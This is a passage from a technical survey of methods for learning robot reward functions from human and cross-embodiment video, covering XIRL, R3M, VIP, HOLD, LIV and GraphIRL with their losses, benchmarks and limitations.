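When video A shows a hand and video B shows a gripper, matching a frame from A to B and back succeeds only if the encoder represents something that changes comparably in both videos, such as how many pens are still on the table. Finger positions do not help because the gripper has no counterpart to them, so the rule favours features of the task over features of the body.

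But the rule does not force the two bodies to have equal embeddings. Suppose the encoder appends a second number to every embedding, 0 for the hand and 5 for the gripper. Every squared distance between the two videos then grows by 25. Every weight is therefore multiplied by $e^{-25}$, which cancels out of the fractions, so the loss does not change. The encoder can align the videos perfectly even if its embeddings show which body is in the video, so they need not be strictly invariant to the body.

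A constant label of this kind does little harm to a goal-distance reward. It lowers the reward by the same amount at every step, which does not change how actions rank when episodes have a fixed length. A trace of the body that varies as the body moves is more serious, because the robot can raise its reward by changing its pose.

### What the encoder learned from pouring and sport

Dwibedi and colleagues tested the rule on the pouring videos from the time-contrastive work and on 13 sports and exercise actions, such as golf swings and squats. They marked key events in each video, for example when liquid starts to leave the bottle, and treated each stretch between events as a phase. They then froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier to name the phase.

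With encoders trained from scratch on pouring, the classifier reached 90.2% accuracy with cycle-consistency, 84.6% with the single-video time-contrastive loss and 83.2% with shuffle and learn. A network trained directly on the phase labels reached 88.4%. With a tenth of the labels, cycle-consistency still reached 86.8%, but the directly trained network fell to 62.0%. Dwibedi and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from comparing different videos during training.

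Cycle-consistency's advantage over the time-contrastive loss nearly vanished when the encoders started from a network already trained on ImageNet. It scored 91.8% against 90.4% on pouring, and 84.5% against 84.0% on sport. XIRL also starts from an ImageNet network, but its problem is harder because its videos differ in the body as well as in the person and the setting.

They also measured how well the embeddings predicted progress through an action, defined as the time between a frame and each key event as a share of the video's length. On pouring videos, encoders trained from scratch with cycle-consistency explained 78% of the variation in progress, against 61% for the time-contrastive loss. Because progress was measured in time, this does not show that the embedding tracks the amount of liquid, although nearest-neighbour searches did retrieve other frames with a half-full glass.

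### XIRL's reward

XIRL trains the encoder on a pool of videos from all the available bodies. The training needs no record of which body appears in which video. The goal embedding $g$ is the average over the last frames of all the videos, and the reward in a state $s$ is the scaled negative squared distance to it,

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\, \lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$, the average distance between the first frame of a demonstration and $g$, keeps the reward in a range that suits the learning algorithm.

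Because XIRL squares the embedding distance, its reward changes little near the goal. A robot that has covered half the distance has removed three quarters of the penalty, and the last tenth of the distance accounts for only 1% of it. The time-contrastive reward has a square-root term that strengthens it near the target, but XIRL has no such term.

XIRL has no reference trajectory, so the robot doesn't have to be at a given stage at a given step. A robot that takes twice as long as the demonstrators still approaches the same $g$, and its total penalty is smaller the sooner it gets there and stays there. The robot also doesn't have to pass through states that only a hand can reach. The frame with five pens in the air affects the encoder's training but doesn't appear directly in the reward.

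Distance to the goal is a sensible measure of progress only if the embeddings lie roughly along a path from start to finish. Zakka and colleagues rely on the alignment to produce such a path. In a two-dimensional plot of four demonstrations by the same body, the XIRL embeddings formed overlapping paths, and distance to the end of the path correlated with progress. The embeddings of a classifier trained to recognise finished tasks showed much less structure.

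### What the videos must have in common

Every video must show the same task, so a new task needs new videos and a new encoder. The videos must also go through the same stages in roughly the same order, which Zakka and colleagues expect even for bodies with very different strategies. Every video must end in success, because its last frame is used to compute the goal embedding. Mattson and colleagues found that XIRL collapses when the training set includes failed attempts.

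A low loss is weak evidence that these conditions hold. Playing B backwards leaves every loss unchanged, because the soft neighbour is a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms, and for trips that start in B the starting and landing positions flip together. If half the training videos showed people opening a drawer and half showed people closing it, an encoder that represents how far the drawer is open would align them all perfectly. But the goal, averaged over the last frames of all the videos, would correspond to a half-open drawer.

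Tasks that people can do in several orders cause a subtler problem. If some people clear the cups first and others the plates, a table with only plates on it is a midpoint in the first group of videos and never appears in the second. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) note in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that alignment yields features that are common to most videos and follow an order in time, as long as the order of the steps varies only a little. Repeated motions are also a problem, as they are for the time-contrastive loss, because a round trip between videos that starts at one stroke of a spoon can return to any other.

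### Sweeping with four different bodies

Zakka and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, X-MAGICAL, to test whether the reward works for a body absent from the videos. The task is a simplified, two-dimensional version of sweeping, seen from above. Three blocks of debris start in a row with random gaps between them, and the agent, starting below, must push all three into a pink zone at the top.

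Three of the four bodies are sticks of different lengths, which can turn and move forwards or backwards. The fourth, the gripper, is a circle with two arms, which it can also open and close. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper have to go back and forth.

Zakka and colleagues generated the demonstrations without people. They trained a policy for each body on the true reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, and kept 1,000 successful runs per body.

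| Body | Mean length of a demonstration (steps) | Practice steps when learning from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | 59.9 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | 81.7 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | 110.8 | 500,000 |

In the main experiment, they trained the encoder on three bodies and used the resulting reward to teach the fourth, holding out each body in turn. Training the encoder took under half an hour on a single graphics card. The agent then practised from scratch. Its policy received the exact positions of the agent and the blocks, and only the reward came from images. The experiment therefore tests the reward without testing whether the agent can learn to interpret images.

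They compared XIRL with three other learned rewards:

- A time-contrastive encoder, in the single-camera variant. Zakka and colleagues gave it XIRL's goal-distance reward in place of the step-by-step comparison.
- LIFS, an earlier method for learning features that different bodies share. It pairs frames by time, on the assumption that all bodies work at the same rate.
- A goal classifier, which learns to tell last frames from earlier ones and uses its output as the reward.

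The unseen bodies learned significantly better with XIRL than with any of the three baselines. The comparison with the time-contrastive encoder is the most informative because the two methods share a reward formula and starting network but learn from the videos differently. In a separate experiment where the videos included the learner's own body, Zakka and Zeng reported that the short stick and the gripper needed roughly two to four times less practice with XIRL than with some of the baselines.

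Another comparison replaced the alignment rule with SimCLR, a contrastive method that pairs altered copies of the same image. It performed poorly when trained only on the sweeping videos. A version trained on ImageNet did much better with the long stick, the easiest body, but also failed with the medium stick.

Agents also learned at least as quickly with XIRL's reward as with the true reward. This is plausible because the true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone. Mattson and colleagues reran the experiment with the medium stick held out and only 200 successful videos for each training body, and XIRL again beat the true reward. On a successful run, the learned reward gave the agent a positive signal throughout, even while it moved away from the zone to fetch more blocks. The agent must make that trip to finish the task, but the true reward stays flat during it.

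They also tested the reward on 400 medium-stick attempts of mixed quality. XIRL's total reward ranked the two attempts in the same order as the true reward for 84% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The benchmark isolates the change of body well because the camera, colours and task stay the same throughout, but this also makes it narrow. Holding out the medium stick is a mild test, since the encoder has seen both a shorter and a longer stick. The gripper differs more, with a new shape and an action that no demonstrator had.

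### Human videos, and an arm that hit the drawer

Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from real videos of people pushing a puck to a target, and used it to train a simulated Sawyer robot arm on the same task. The main competitor, an earlier method called reinforcement learning with videos, needs people to label matching pairs of human and robot frames, while XIRL does not. According to Zakka and Zeng, the arm reached 80% of total performance roughly 85% faster with XIRL's reward than with the competitor.

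Part of that gap may come from the software, because Zakka and colleagues copied the competitor's results from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Accounts also differ on whether XIRL's arm was trained with the environment's own reward as well as its learned reward. Zakka and colleagues write that they do not use the environment's reward to learn the policy, though they mention adding it as an option, while Kumar and colleagues describe XIRL as having used it.

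For a second task, opening a drawer, they plotted the learned reward along recorded attempts. In one failed attempt, the arm collided with the drawer. The environment's reward stayed at zero, while XIRL gave partial reward for moving towards the drawer. Zakka and colleagues count this in XIRL's favour, and it is an advantage for exploration, since an arm that has reached the drawer is closer to opening it than one that is elsewhere.

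The same example shows that the reward can miss collisions. All the demonstrations succeed, so the encoder never trains on a collision, and nothing in the loss pushes collisions far from the goal in the embedding space. A crash into the drawer and a careful approach can end with the arm in almost the same place, and a goal-distance reward depends only on where the arm is. Dwibedi and colleagues had used their embeddings to flag unusual behaviour by measuring the distance from a typical run. In a video of a bench press that went wrong, this distance jumped at the moment of trouble. XIRL's reward drops the reference trajectory that this check needs.

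Zakka and colleagues also filmed people moving five pens from a table to a mug and then to a glass. The 93 videos show nine ways of doing this, including with a bare hand, tweezers, kitchen tongs, ski gloves and a lobster-claw costume. Average times ranged from 10.8 seconds for a full hand to 38.1 seconds for a pair of clamps. In videos kept out of training, an attempt that dropped the pens outside the glass ended with a low reward, and one that left them in the mug earned roughly half the reward of a complete transfer. The reward can therefore register partial success, but these results don't show that it works with a new tool, because all nine ways of handling the pens appeared in the training videos. Zakka and colleagues did not use this reward to train a robot.

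### XIRL as a baseline in later work

Zakka and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and left learning on a real robot to future work. Kumar and colleagues later tested XIRL on a real xArm robot. They learned rewards from human videos that looked quite different from the robot's surroundings, a mismatch that degrades XIRL. They then trained policies in simulation and ran them on the robot for 15 trials per task. With XIRL's reward, the robot succeeded in 26% of trials at reaching a target, 27% at pushing a cube and 6% at putting a peg in a box. With a hand-designed reward, it succeeded in 93%, 47% and 60%.

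Even within X-MAGICAL, later methods improved on XIRL. *Learn what matters* (2022) reports significantly better performance on Zakka and colleagues' demonstrations. From the numbers that describe the scene, its method selects those that best distinguish expert behaviour from near-random behaviour. The positions of the blocks did this more clearly than the position of the robot, so the method described the task without the body and without aligning videos. *What Matters to You?* (2023) trained a reward with XIRL's code and found that it tracked the robot's progress through space but did worse than a competing method on tasks that also involved avoiding an area or keeping objects grouped.

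Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) still use this basic method in *GORDON*. They train with the cycle-consistency loss and reward the robot for approaching the average last frame. They compute the embedding from detected objects, because they consider rewards from raw pixels brittle, and they leave out the robot. They also found distance alone ambiguous near the end of a task, where several states can be close to the goal without meeting the conditions for success. They therefore add a bonus that the robot receives only when a separate classifier is confident that the task is done.

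## Training one model on everyday human video: R3M and VIP

The pouring robot and XIRL each needed an encoder trained on videos filmed for that one task. In 2022 two research teams each trained a single encoder on everyday video instead and used it, unchanged, for many robot tasks. These encoders, R3M and VIP, both learned from Ego4D, which contains more than 3,500 hours of first-person video recorded by people wearing cameras in over 70 locations. The wearers cook, assemble things and socialise, and each clip has a short text description of what happens in it.

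An Ego4D clip shows one event, once, through one camera. Everyday video of this kind lacks the synchronised recordings used by time-contrastive networks and the many videos of one task used by XIRL. Neither R3M nor VIP has a training term that compares two viewpoints or two bodies. Both rely instead on the variety of the training video. An encoder trained on thousands of kitchens, hands and camera angles may also work on video of a gripper in a new kitchen.

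### A halfway step: DVD

A year earlier, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, had used varied footage but still explicitly compared human and robot videos. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) is a classifier that takes two videos and estimates whether they show the same task. The human clips came from Something-Something, a crowd-sourced collection of about 220,000 short videos sorted into 174 basic actions. Chen and colleagues added 120 robot demonstrations for each of three tasks. A human clip and a robot clip with the same label count as a match, so training pushes the classifier to ignore the body.

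To set a task, a person films one demonstration. The robot uses a learned model to predict a video of the outcome of each of many candidate movements, then carries out the movement whose video DVD scores as most similar to the demonstration. On a real arm in a setting not used in training, DVD trained with six categories of human video closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box to the left, a task also not used in training, in 14 of 20. Trained on robot videos alone, it succeeded 5 and 6 times. With 12 categories of human video, the counts were 10 and 9, lower than with six. DVD needs a task label on every clip and some robot demonstrations, though in simulation 20 per task worked almost as well as 120.

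### R3M: three training terms

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, needed no robot data to train their encoder. Their loss has three parts.

The first is a time-contrastive loss, close to the single-camera variant of time-contrastive networks. From each clip, training draws three frames in order, $i$, $j$ and $k$, with embeddings $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_k$, and a frame from a different clip with embedding $z'$. With $S$ for the negative distance between two embeddings, the loss is

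$$L_{\text{time}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i, z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i, z_j)} + e^{S(z_i, z_k)} + e^{S(z_i, z')}}.$$

The loss falls when frame $i$ lies closer to $j$ than to the later frame $k$ or to a frame from the other clip. All the frames of a clip come from one moving camera, so the loss has the same weakness as the single-camera variant, and the encoder may learn to represent where the wearer's head points.

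The second part uses the written descriptions. A small network receives the embeddings of a clip's first frame and a later frame, along with a sentence such as "putting the apple on the plate", and scores how well the change between the frames completes the task described. Training raises the score for later frames over earlier ones, and for the clip that matches the sentence over one that doesn't. For these scores to be accurate, the encoder has to represent the apple and the plate. This term is also R3M's only link between different people, because clips from two kitchens with similar sentences have to produce similar scores.

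The third part is a small sparsity penalty on the size of the numbers in the embedding, which drives many of them towards zero. Nair and colleagues expected compact embeddings to help when a robot learns from few demonstrations, because fewer irrelevant features could then drift from their values in the demonstrations.

### R3M as the robot's eyes

Nair and colleagues used R3M as a frozen image encoder, not as a reward. Its embedding replaced the camera image as input to a policy, which also received the robot's joint or gripper readings and learned to copy demonstrations. They named rewards as a direction for future work.

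The main test covered 12 simulated tasks: five with a single arm on a table, five in a kitchen, and two with a many-fingered hand. It used three camera positions and three demonstration set sizes for each task, ranging from 5 to 25 demonstrations for most tasks and from 25 to 100 for the hand. Policies with R3M succeeded 62.4% of the time on average. This was more than 20 percentage points above policies whose visual encoders were trained from scratch, and more than 10 points above policies with any of three existing encoders, including CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. R3M had the highest success rate on 11 of the 12 tasks and from every camera position.

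Nair and colleagues removed the parts of R3M one at a time and found that language mattered most. Without it, the average fell to 53.2%, and the result on the many-fingered hand fell from 65.0% to 45.6%. Without the penalty on the sum of the embedding's absolute values, the average was 59.4%.

The R3M paper also tested how much of the gain came from the footage. On the kitchen tasks, MoCo, a standard image-contrastive method, reached 34% when trained on ImageNet photographs and 42% when trained on the same Ego4D frames as R3M. R3M reached 53%. The footage contributed about 8 points and R3M's loss about 11.

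In a real student apartment, a robot arm learned five household tasks from 20 demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 56% of trials with R3M and 24% with CLIP. R3M's lead was small for closing a drawer (80% against 70%) and large for putting lettuce in a pan (60% against 0%).

### VIP: human video as goal-reaching data

In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) wanted an encoder that would supply the reward as well as the visual representation. They kept R3M's network, training settings and Ego4D subset (about 72,000 clips with 4.3 million frames), but left out the text and replaced the loss with one derived from reinforcement learning.

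Take any clip, call its last frame the goal $g$, and suppose that the person was trying to get there. Give the person a reward of $-1$ for every step at which the goal has not yet appeared:

$$r(o, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } o = g \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The *value* of a frame, $V(o; g)$, is the discounted total of the rewards still to come. Someone who takes the shortest route and has $K$ steps left collects

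$$V(o; g) = -(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}) = -\frac{1 - \gamma^K}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With VIP's $\gamma$ of 0.98, a frame one step from the goal has a value of $-1$, ten steps away $-9.1$, and fifty steps away $-31.8$. The value measures the time remaining, so a network that could estimate it for any picture and any goal would provide a dense reward. Any stretch of a clip can serve as a shorter clip, so VIP trains on random stretches and treats the last frame of each as a goal.

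### How the actions drop out

The usual way to learn from fixed recordings is to look for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from what the recordings contain:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(o_t, g)\Big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^D\big).$$

Here $d^\pi$ is how often the policy visits each frame-action pair, and $d^D$ is how often that pair occurs in the recordings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, grows as the two become more different. Video does not record actions, so this problem cannot be solved directly.

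Ma and colleagues solve its *dual* instead. An optimisation problem with constraints has a partner problem with one unknown for each constraint, and under suitable conditions the two have the same optimum. The constraints here are a kind of bookkeeping: a policy can be in a frame only as often as it starts there or arrives from another frame. The unknown that belongs to each of these constraints is the value $V(o; g)$. For a given goal, the dual is

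$$\min_V \; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(o_0; g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(r(o,g) + \gamma V(o'; g) - V(o; g)\big)\Big],$$

where $o_0$ is a first frame and $o$, $o'$ are two consecutive frames. The actions are gone. In the original problem they determined which frame comes next, and the recording already shows that. The step is valid if the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

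A second network could now learn $V$. Ma and colleagues let the encoder do it by setting

$$V(o; g) = -\lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

The theory does not require this modelling choice, which makes the distance symmetric, so the distance from $o$ to $g$ equals the distance from $g$ to $o$. But many tasks are much easier in one direction. For example, an egg is easy to break but cannot be put back together. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem but saw no effect on performance.

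### What the loss does to the frames

Write $d(o)$ for the distance $\lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$. The loss that trains the encoder is then

$$L = (1 - \gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\big)\Big].$$

The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal frame. The second term is small when $d(o)$ exceeds $d(o')$, so it pushes the earlier frame of each consecutive pair away from the goal and pulls the later one closer. Together, the two terms keep the ends of the clip near each other and spread out the middle frames according to how much time is left.

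The exponential gives more weight to steps that move away from the goal. Suppose one step of a clip changes the distance to the goal from 10 to 9, and another changes it from 9 to 10. Their exponents are $1 + 0.98 \times 9 - 10 = -0.18$ and $1 + 0.98 \times 10 - 9 = 1.8$. The exponentials are 0.84 and 6.05, so the second step counts about seven times as much.

Time-contrastive learning pairs neighbouring frames as positives, while VIP pairs the first and last frames of a clip. VIP never uses the frames in between as explicit negatives for the goal, but they end up in order because each frame's distance to the goal depends on the next frame's. Ma and colleagues prove that if the embedding distance equals the true remaining time, it falls at every step along a shortest path to the goal.

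People in everyday video don't always take the shortest route. Repeated movements cause the same problem here as in time-contrastive training, and Wang and colleagues point out that pauses do too.

The published formulas disagree about the signs in this loss. The dual contains the reward $r$, which is $-1$, but the main text's formula for the final loss contains $-r$, which is $+1$. That change is correct. Training the encoder means maximising the dual's value, which is the same as minimising its negative, and a minus sign appears in front of the logarithm. Ma and colleagues then use the inequality

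$$-\log \mathbb{E}[e^x] \le \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-x}]$$

to move the minus sign into the exponent, where it reverses every term. The main text's formula reverses the reward but not the two distances. Taken literally, it would train the encoder to place later frames farther from the goal than earlier ones. The pseudocode in the appendix reverses all three terms, and the formula given above follows it.

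The signs of the distances affect training, but the reward's sign does not. The sampling never picks the goal itself as the frame $o$, so the reward is the same constant in every exponent. It comes out of the logarithm as a fixed term in the loss that doesn't depend on the encoder.

### The progress-difference reward

To give a robot a task, someone supplies a picture of the finished result. VIP then pays the robot for each step that brings its camera image closer to that picture in the embedding space:

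$$R(o_t, o_{t+1}) = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

Ma and colleagues justify this with the reward-shaping result that Fu and colleagues also built on, and credit it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. If the shaping function $\Phi$ is the negative distance to the goal, the progress-difference reward splits into two pieces:

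$$\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a shaping term, which does not affect the best policy, and the rest is a goal-distance reward scaled by $1-\gamma$. For a step from distance 10 to distance 9, the shaping term is $1.18$ and the scaled goal-distance reward is $-0.18$, which add up to 1. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy, but the progress-difference reward is clearly positive for each good step, while the goal-distance reward is only a slightly smaller penalty.

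The guarantee only covers the comparison between these two rewards. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can't correct errors in the embedding distance. If the embedding puts a failed attempt close to the goal image, the goal-distance reward and the shaped reward are wrong in the same way.

### Twelve kitchen tasks and a stronger optimiser

Ma and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated kitchen where a seven-joint arm handles household objects. They used 12 tasks, three camera positions and three random seeds, for a total of 108 runs per encoder and difficulty level. The gripper starts near the object in the easy setting, and above the edge of the stove for every task in the hard setting. The goal is a single image, the last frame of a demonstration.

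In the first experiment, a planner chose the arm's movements. At each step it proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, ran them in the simulator and scored them with the reward. When the progress differences along a sequence are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, so the score depends only on the distance at the last frame. Because the simulator gave the exact result of each sequence, success depended mostly on whether the reward scored good results above bad ones.

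The planner solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP's reward. VIP was the only encoder that produced more than trivial progress in the hard setting. The other encoders were R3M, CLIP, MoCo and a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, all with the same type of network and reward formula.

Then Ma and colleagues gave the planner more sequences to choose from. VIP's success rate rose to 44% with the largest search they tried. With R3M and the ImageNet classifier, the strongest rivals, more search often made the results worse. A planner that tries more sequences gets better at finding a high score, but if the reward has errors, some of the highest-scoring sequences don't do the task, and a larger search finds those more often. Several of the rival rewards even left the arm farther from its goal position, on average, than it had been at the start.

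In a second experiment, a policy learned by trial and error, using VIP's frozen encoder for both its visual representation and its reward. It succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than policies using the other encoders. With the same visual representation but only a sparse reward for success, the policy solved nothing. A policy given a sparse reward and the exact positions of all the objects made no progress either, so VIP's dense reward was essential.

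### Why a good encoder can make a bad reward

R3M and VIP, both trained on Ego4D, are about equally good as inputs to a policy, although R3M does poorly as a reward. In an imitation test that Ma and colleagues modelled on the one in the R3M paper, R3M succeeded in 55.9% of trials and VIP in 53.6%. Encoders trained on ImageNet or on captioned pictures from the internet succeeded in 41.8% to 45.0% of trials.

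A policy can extract a cup's position from an embedding even if the numbers are arranged awkwardly, because it learns how to interpret them. A goal-distance or progress-difference reward reduces the whole embedding to one distance, so its quality depends on whether that distance falls smoothly as the task advances.

Ma and colleagues measured smoothness on real-robot recordings by counting the steps at which the distance to the last frame rose instead of falling. This happened at 24% of steps with VIP, 32% with R3M, and 44% with CLIP, so VIP's curve was the smoothest.

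The footage alone does not explain VIP's advantage, because encoders that other methods had trained on Ego4D also made poor rewards. Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that fits each frame's distance to that of the next frame but doesn't pull the first and last frames together. It beat all the older encoders in the easy setting but fell far behind VIP in the hard one, where the arm has farther to go and the reward has to guide it correctly for longer.

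They also compared VIP's reward with the simulator's hand-written reward, which combines the errors in the object's and the robot's positions with bonuses for getting close. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the two were highly correlated from at least one of the three cameras, with $R^2$ as high as 0.95. On the other four, no camera gave a high correlation. Counting the best of three cameras is generous, since a viewpoint-invariant reward would agree with the hand-written one equally well from all three.

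### Twenty demonstrations on a real robot

For the real-robot test, Ma and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and 10 demonstrations plus 20 failed attempts for a fourth, closing a drawer. The robot learned from these recordings without any practice. *Behaviour cloning*, which simply copies the recorded actions, gives every step the same weight. *Reward-weighted regression* multiplies each step's weight by $e^{\tau R}$, where $R$ is the progress-difference reward and $\tau$ is a constant, so steps that bring the scene closer to the goal count for more. The goal embedding was the average of the embeddings of the demonstrations' last frames.

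Each figure below is the percentage of successes in ten trials.

| Task | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain copying | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain copying | No pretraining, plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

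The most informative comparison is between the two VIP columns, which share an encoder and differ only in whether the reward is used. The reward helped on every task, with a gain of 70 points on the towel. R3M's reward also helped with the drawer and the bottle, though Nair and colleagues had not designed it for that purpose. It did not help on the two tasks with several stages. Each figure comes from ten trials, which is too few to read much into differences of 10 or 20 points.

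When Ma and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on the 20 or so recordings for each task, the robot failed every time, and its safety system almost always stopped it before it could do damage. VIP's success therefore depended mostly on pretraining with Ego4D.

In the R3M paper, plain copying folded a towel in 40% of trials, compared with none in Ma and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues note that the hardware and tasks differed, and that Nair's team chose a separate camera angle for each task, while their own tests used one angle for everything. The comparison is uncontrolled, but it suggests that a frozen encoder can depend a good deal on the camera's position.

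### Generalisation without a test of invariance

VIP learned from videos of human hands and then produced useful rewards for a robot it had never seen. This is strong evidence that its features generalise, but little evidence that they are invariant, meaning that embeddings stay equal across bodies and viewpoints. In all of Ma and colleagues' tests, the goal image came from the same scene and camera as the robot's current image, so the reward never had to match a hand with a gripper or a left view with a right view. An encoder could represent the body and camera angle in detail and still pass these tests.

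XIRL's test was harder in this respect, because its goal embedding was averaged over other bodies. VIP avoids this difficulty by using a goal image from the robot's own camera. This works if someone can arrange the scene by hand and photograph it, and if a photograph is enough to define success. Ma and colleagues point out that a photograph isn't enough when the task includes instructions for intermediate steps.

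### HOLD and LIV

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) pursued the same idea as VIP at the same time in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*. Their method, HOLD, learns from the Something-Something clips without using the labels. They liken varied human video to *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the look and physics of a simulator so widely that the real world falls within the range. One version of HOLD predicts the number of steps from one frame to another, so the distance can differ by direction. The other uses the single-camera time-contrastive loss. Added to a sparse reward for success, the time-contrastive version taught a simulated arm to push a puck with about a tenth of the practice that the sparse reward alone required. For opening a drawer it needed less than an eighteenth, but only when given an extra image of the halfway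 point.

Without the sparse reward, the arm in the pushing task quickly moved to its position in the goal picture and ignored the puck. Because the arm moves in nearly every frame, its position is a strong clue to how much time has passed, so a distance trained on time can end up mainly tracking the arm. More varied training footage doesn't prevent this, because the hand in human video also moves while the object often sits still.

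Alakuijala and colleagues used distances in R3M's embedding space as a reward and got worse results than with the time-contrastive HOLD on both tasks, although R3M had learned from far more footage. They also found that the goal-distance reward worked better than the progress-difference reward that VIP uses, perhaps because differences between consecutive frames are noisier. Under shaping theory, both rewards have the same best policy, so this noise may determine which is easier to learn from. They could not pick the best model in advance, because how well a model ordered the frames of unseen human videos did not predict how well it trained a robot.

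*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP to accept a sentence as the goal instead of a picture. It started from CLIP and was trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of first-person kitchen videos with 90,000 segments, each with a written description. LIV's loss adds to VIP's a contrastive term that pulls the last frame of a video towards its description. VIP's loss itself becomes the contrastive loss that trained CLIP, apart from a constant, when the video is just its last frame repeated and the goal is the sentence. Although its pretraining footage contained no robots, LIV could in many cases produce a dense reward for videos of unseen robots from a sentence alone.

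### What has replaced them

As encoders, R3M and VIP now have many competitors. Wang and colleagues describe VC-1, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. Training it on larger and more varied data improved the average result across tasks but did not produce one encoder that was best at all of them. AcTOL, another successor, changes the assumption in R3M's language term that later frames always fit the description better, because clips often continue after the action ends.

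Video-language reward models, which take a whole video and a written instruction as input, have replaced R3M and VIP as rewards. Robometer, for example, is trained to predict progress in each frame and which of two attempts is better, and its training data include failed and clumsy attempts. The losses used in R3M and VIP treat every clip as progress towards its last frame, so they provide little training signal for recognizing failure.

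Some newer models still use VIP's central idea. RynnValue, for example, learns from video timestamps to estimate the time remaining until a goal, and turns its estimates into a dense reward through shaping. Like the other recent models, it trains on a mix of sources that goes well beyond first-person human video. Wang and colleagues caution that these models' successes don't show whether feedback learned from human video alone would help robots as much.

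## Rewards computed from objects instead of pixels

XIRL, R3M and VIP all pass the whole camera image to an encoder, which has to learn from videos that the arm, the lighting and the colour of the table don't matter. That learning can fail, as it did in HOLD, where the simulated arm ignored the puck.

Another family of methods uses a detector or tracker to locate the objects in each frame, then discards the image and learns a reward that depends only on the objects' positions or motion. Because the encoder never receives details such as a mug's colour, it doesn't need to be trained to ignore them.

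### GraphIRL: boxes and distances

Kumar and colleagues built GraphIRL on XIRL. An off-the-shelf detector, trained on YouTube footage to find hands and objects, draws a rectangle, or *bounding box*, around each one. GraphIRL keeps the coordinates of two opposite corners of each box and the distances between the boxes' centres, and discards the image.

These numbers go into an *interaction network*, a design that researchers first used to model how physical objects affect one another. If $o_i$ is the list of numbers for object $i$, and there are $m$ objects, the embedding $\psi$ is

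$$\psi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_{\text{agg}}\Big(\phi_s(o_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{\text{in}}(o_i, o_j)\Big).$$

All three $\phi$s are small neural networks. $\phi_s$ takes one object as input, $\phi_{\text{in}}$ takes a pair, and $\phi_{\text{agg}}$ combines the results. The pairs matter because the task depends mostly on where a peg is relative to the box. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the interaction network with a plain network that received all the objects in one list, success at a pushing task fell from 80% to 61%.

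The rest of the method is the same as XIRL, with the same cycle-consistency loss and the same squared distance to a goal embedding. Comparing the two therefore mostly shows the effect of changing the input.

GraphIRL keeps some information about the body, because the hand or gripper has a box too. The encoder receives the box's position and size but nothing about the fingers.

### Learning in one visual style and working in another

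In the original X-MAGICAL sweeping benchmark, only the blocks' positions vary. Kumar and colleagues added a "diverse" version in which each block has a random orientation, one of four colours, one of six shapes, and a size between 0.75 and 1.25 times the usual. They learned a reward from three bodies in one version, then used it to train the fourth body in the other.

With rewards learned in the original version, the gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, and the long stick succeeded 99% and 56% of the time. When the rewards were learned in the other version and used in the original, GraphIRL did better with three of the four bodies. The two methods did about equally well when learning and practice used the same version, so XIRL could handle a new body but not a new body and new-looking blocks together. The test measures more than the effect of appearance, since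 a block's shape and size also change its box.

Protopapa and colleagues tested the effect of colour alone, using recordings of simulated attempts to open a box and put two shoes in it. They divided the average total reward of the successful attempts by that of the failed ones. The rewards are negative, so a ratio below 1 means that successes score better. GraphIRL's ratio was 0.79 both before and after they recoloured the scene. XIRL's rose from 0.90 to 1.76, so failures now scored better than successes.

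### Reach, Push and Peg in Box

Kumar and colleagues then learned rewards from videos of people and used those rewards to train a simulated xArm robot on three tasks. In *Reach*, the robot moves its gripper to a red disc. In *Push*, it pushes a cube to a target, and in *Peg in Box*, it lowers a peg into a box without hitting the sides. The tasks had 256, 198 and 162 videos, respectively, with objects and backgrounds that looked nothing like those in the simulator.

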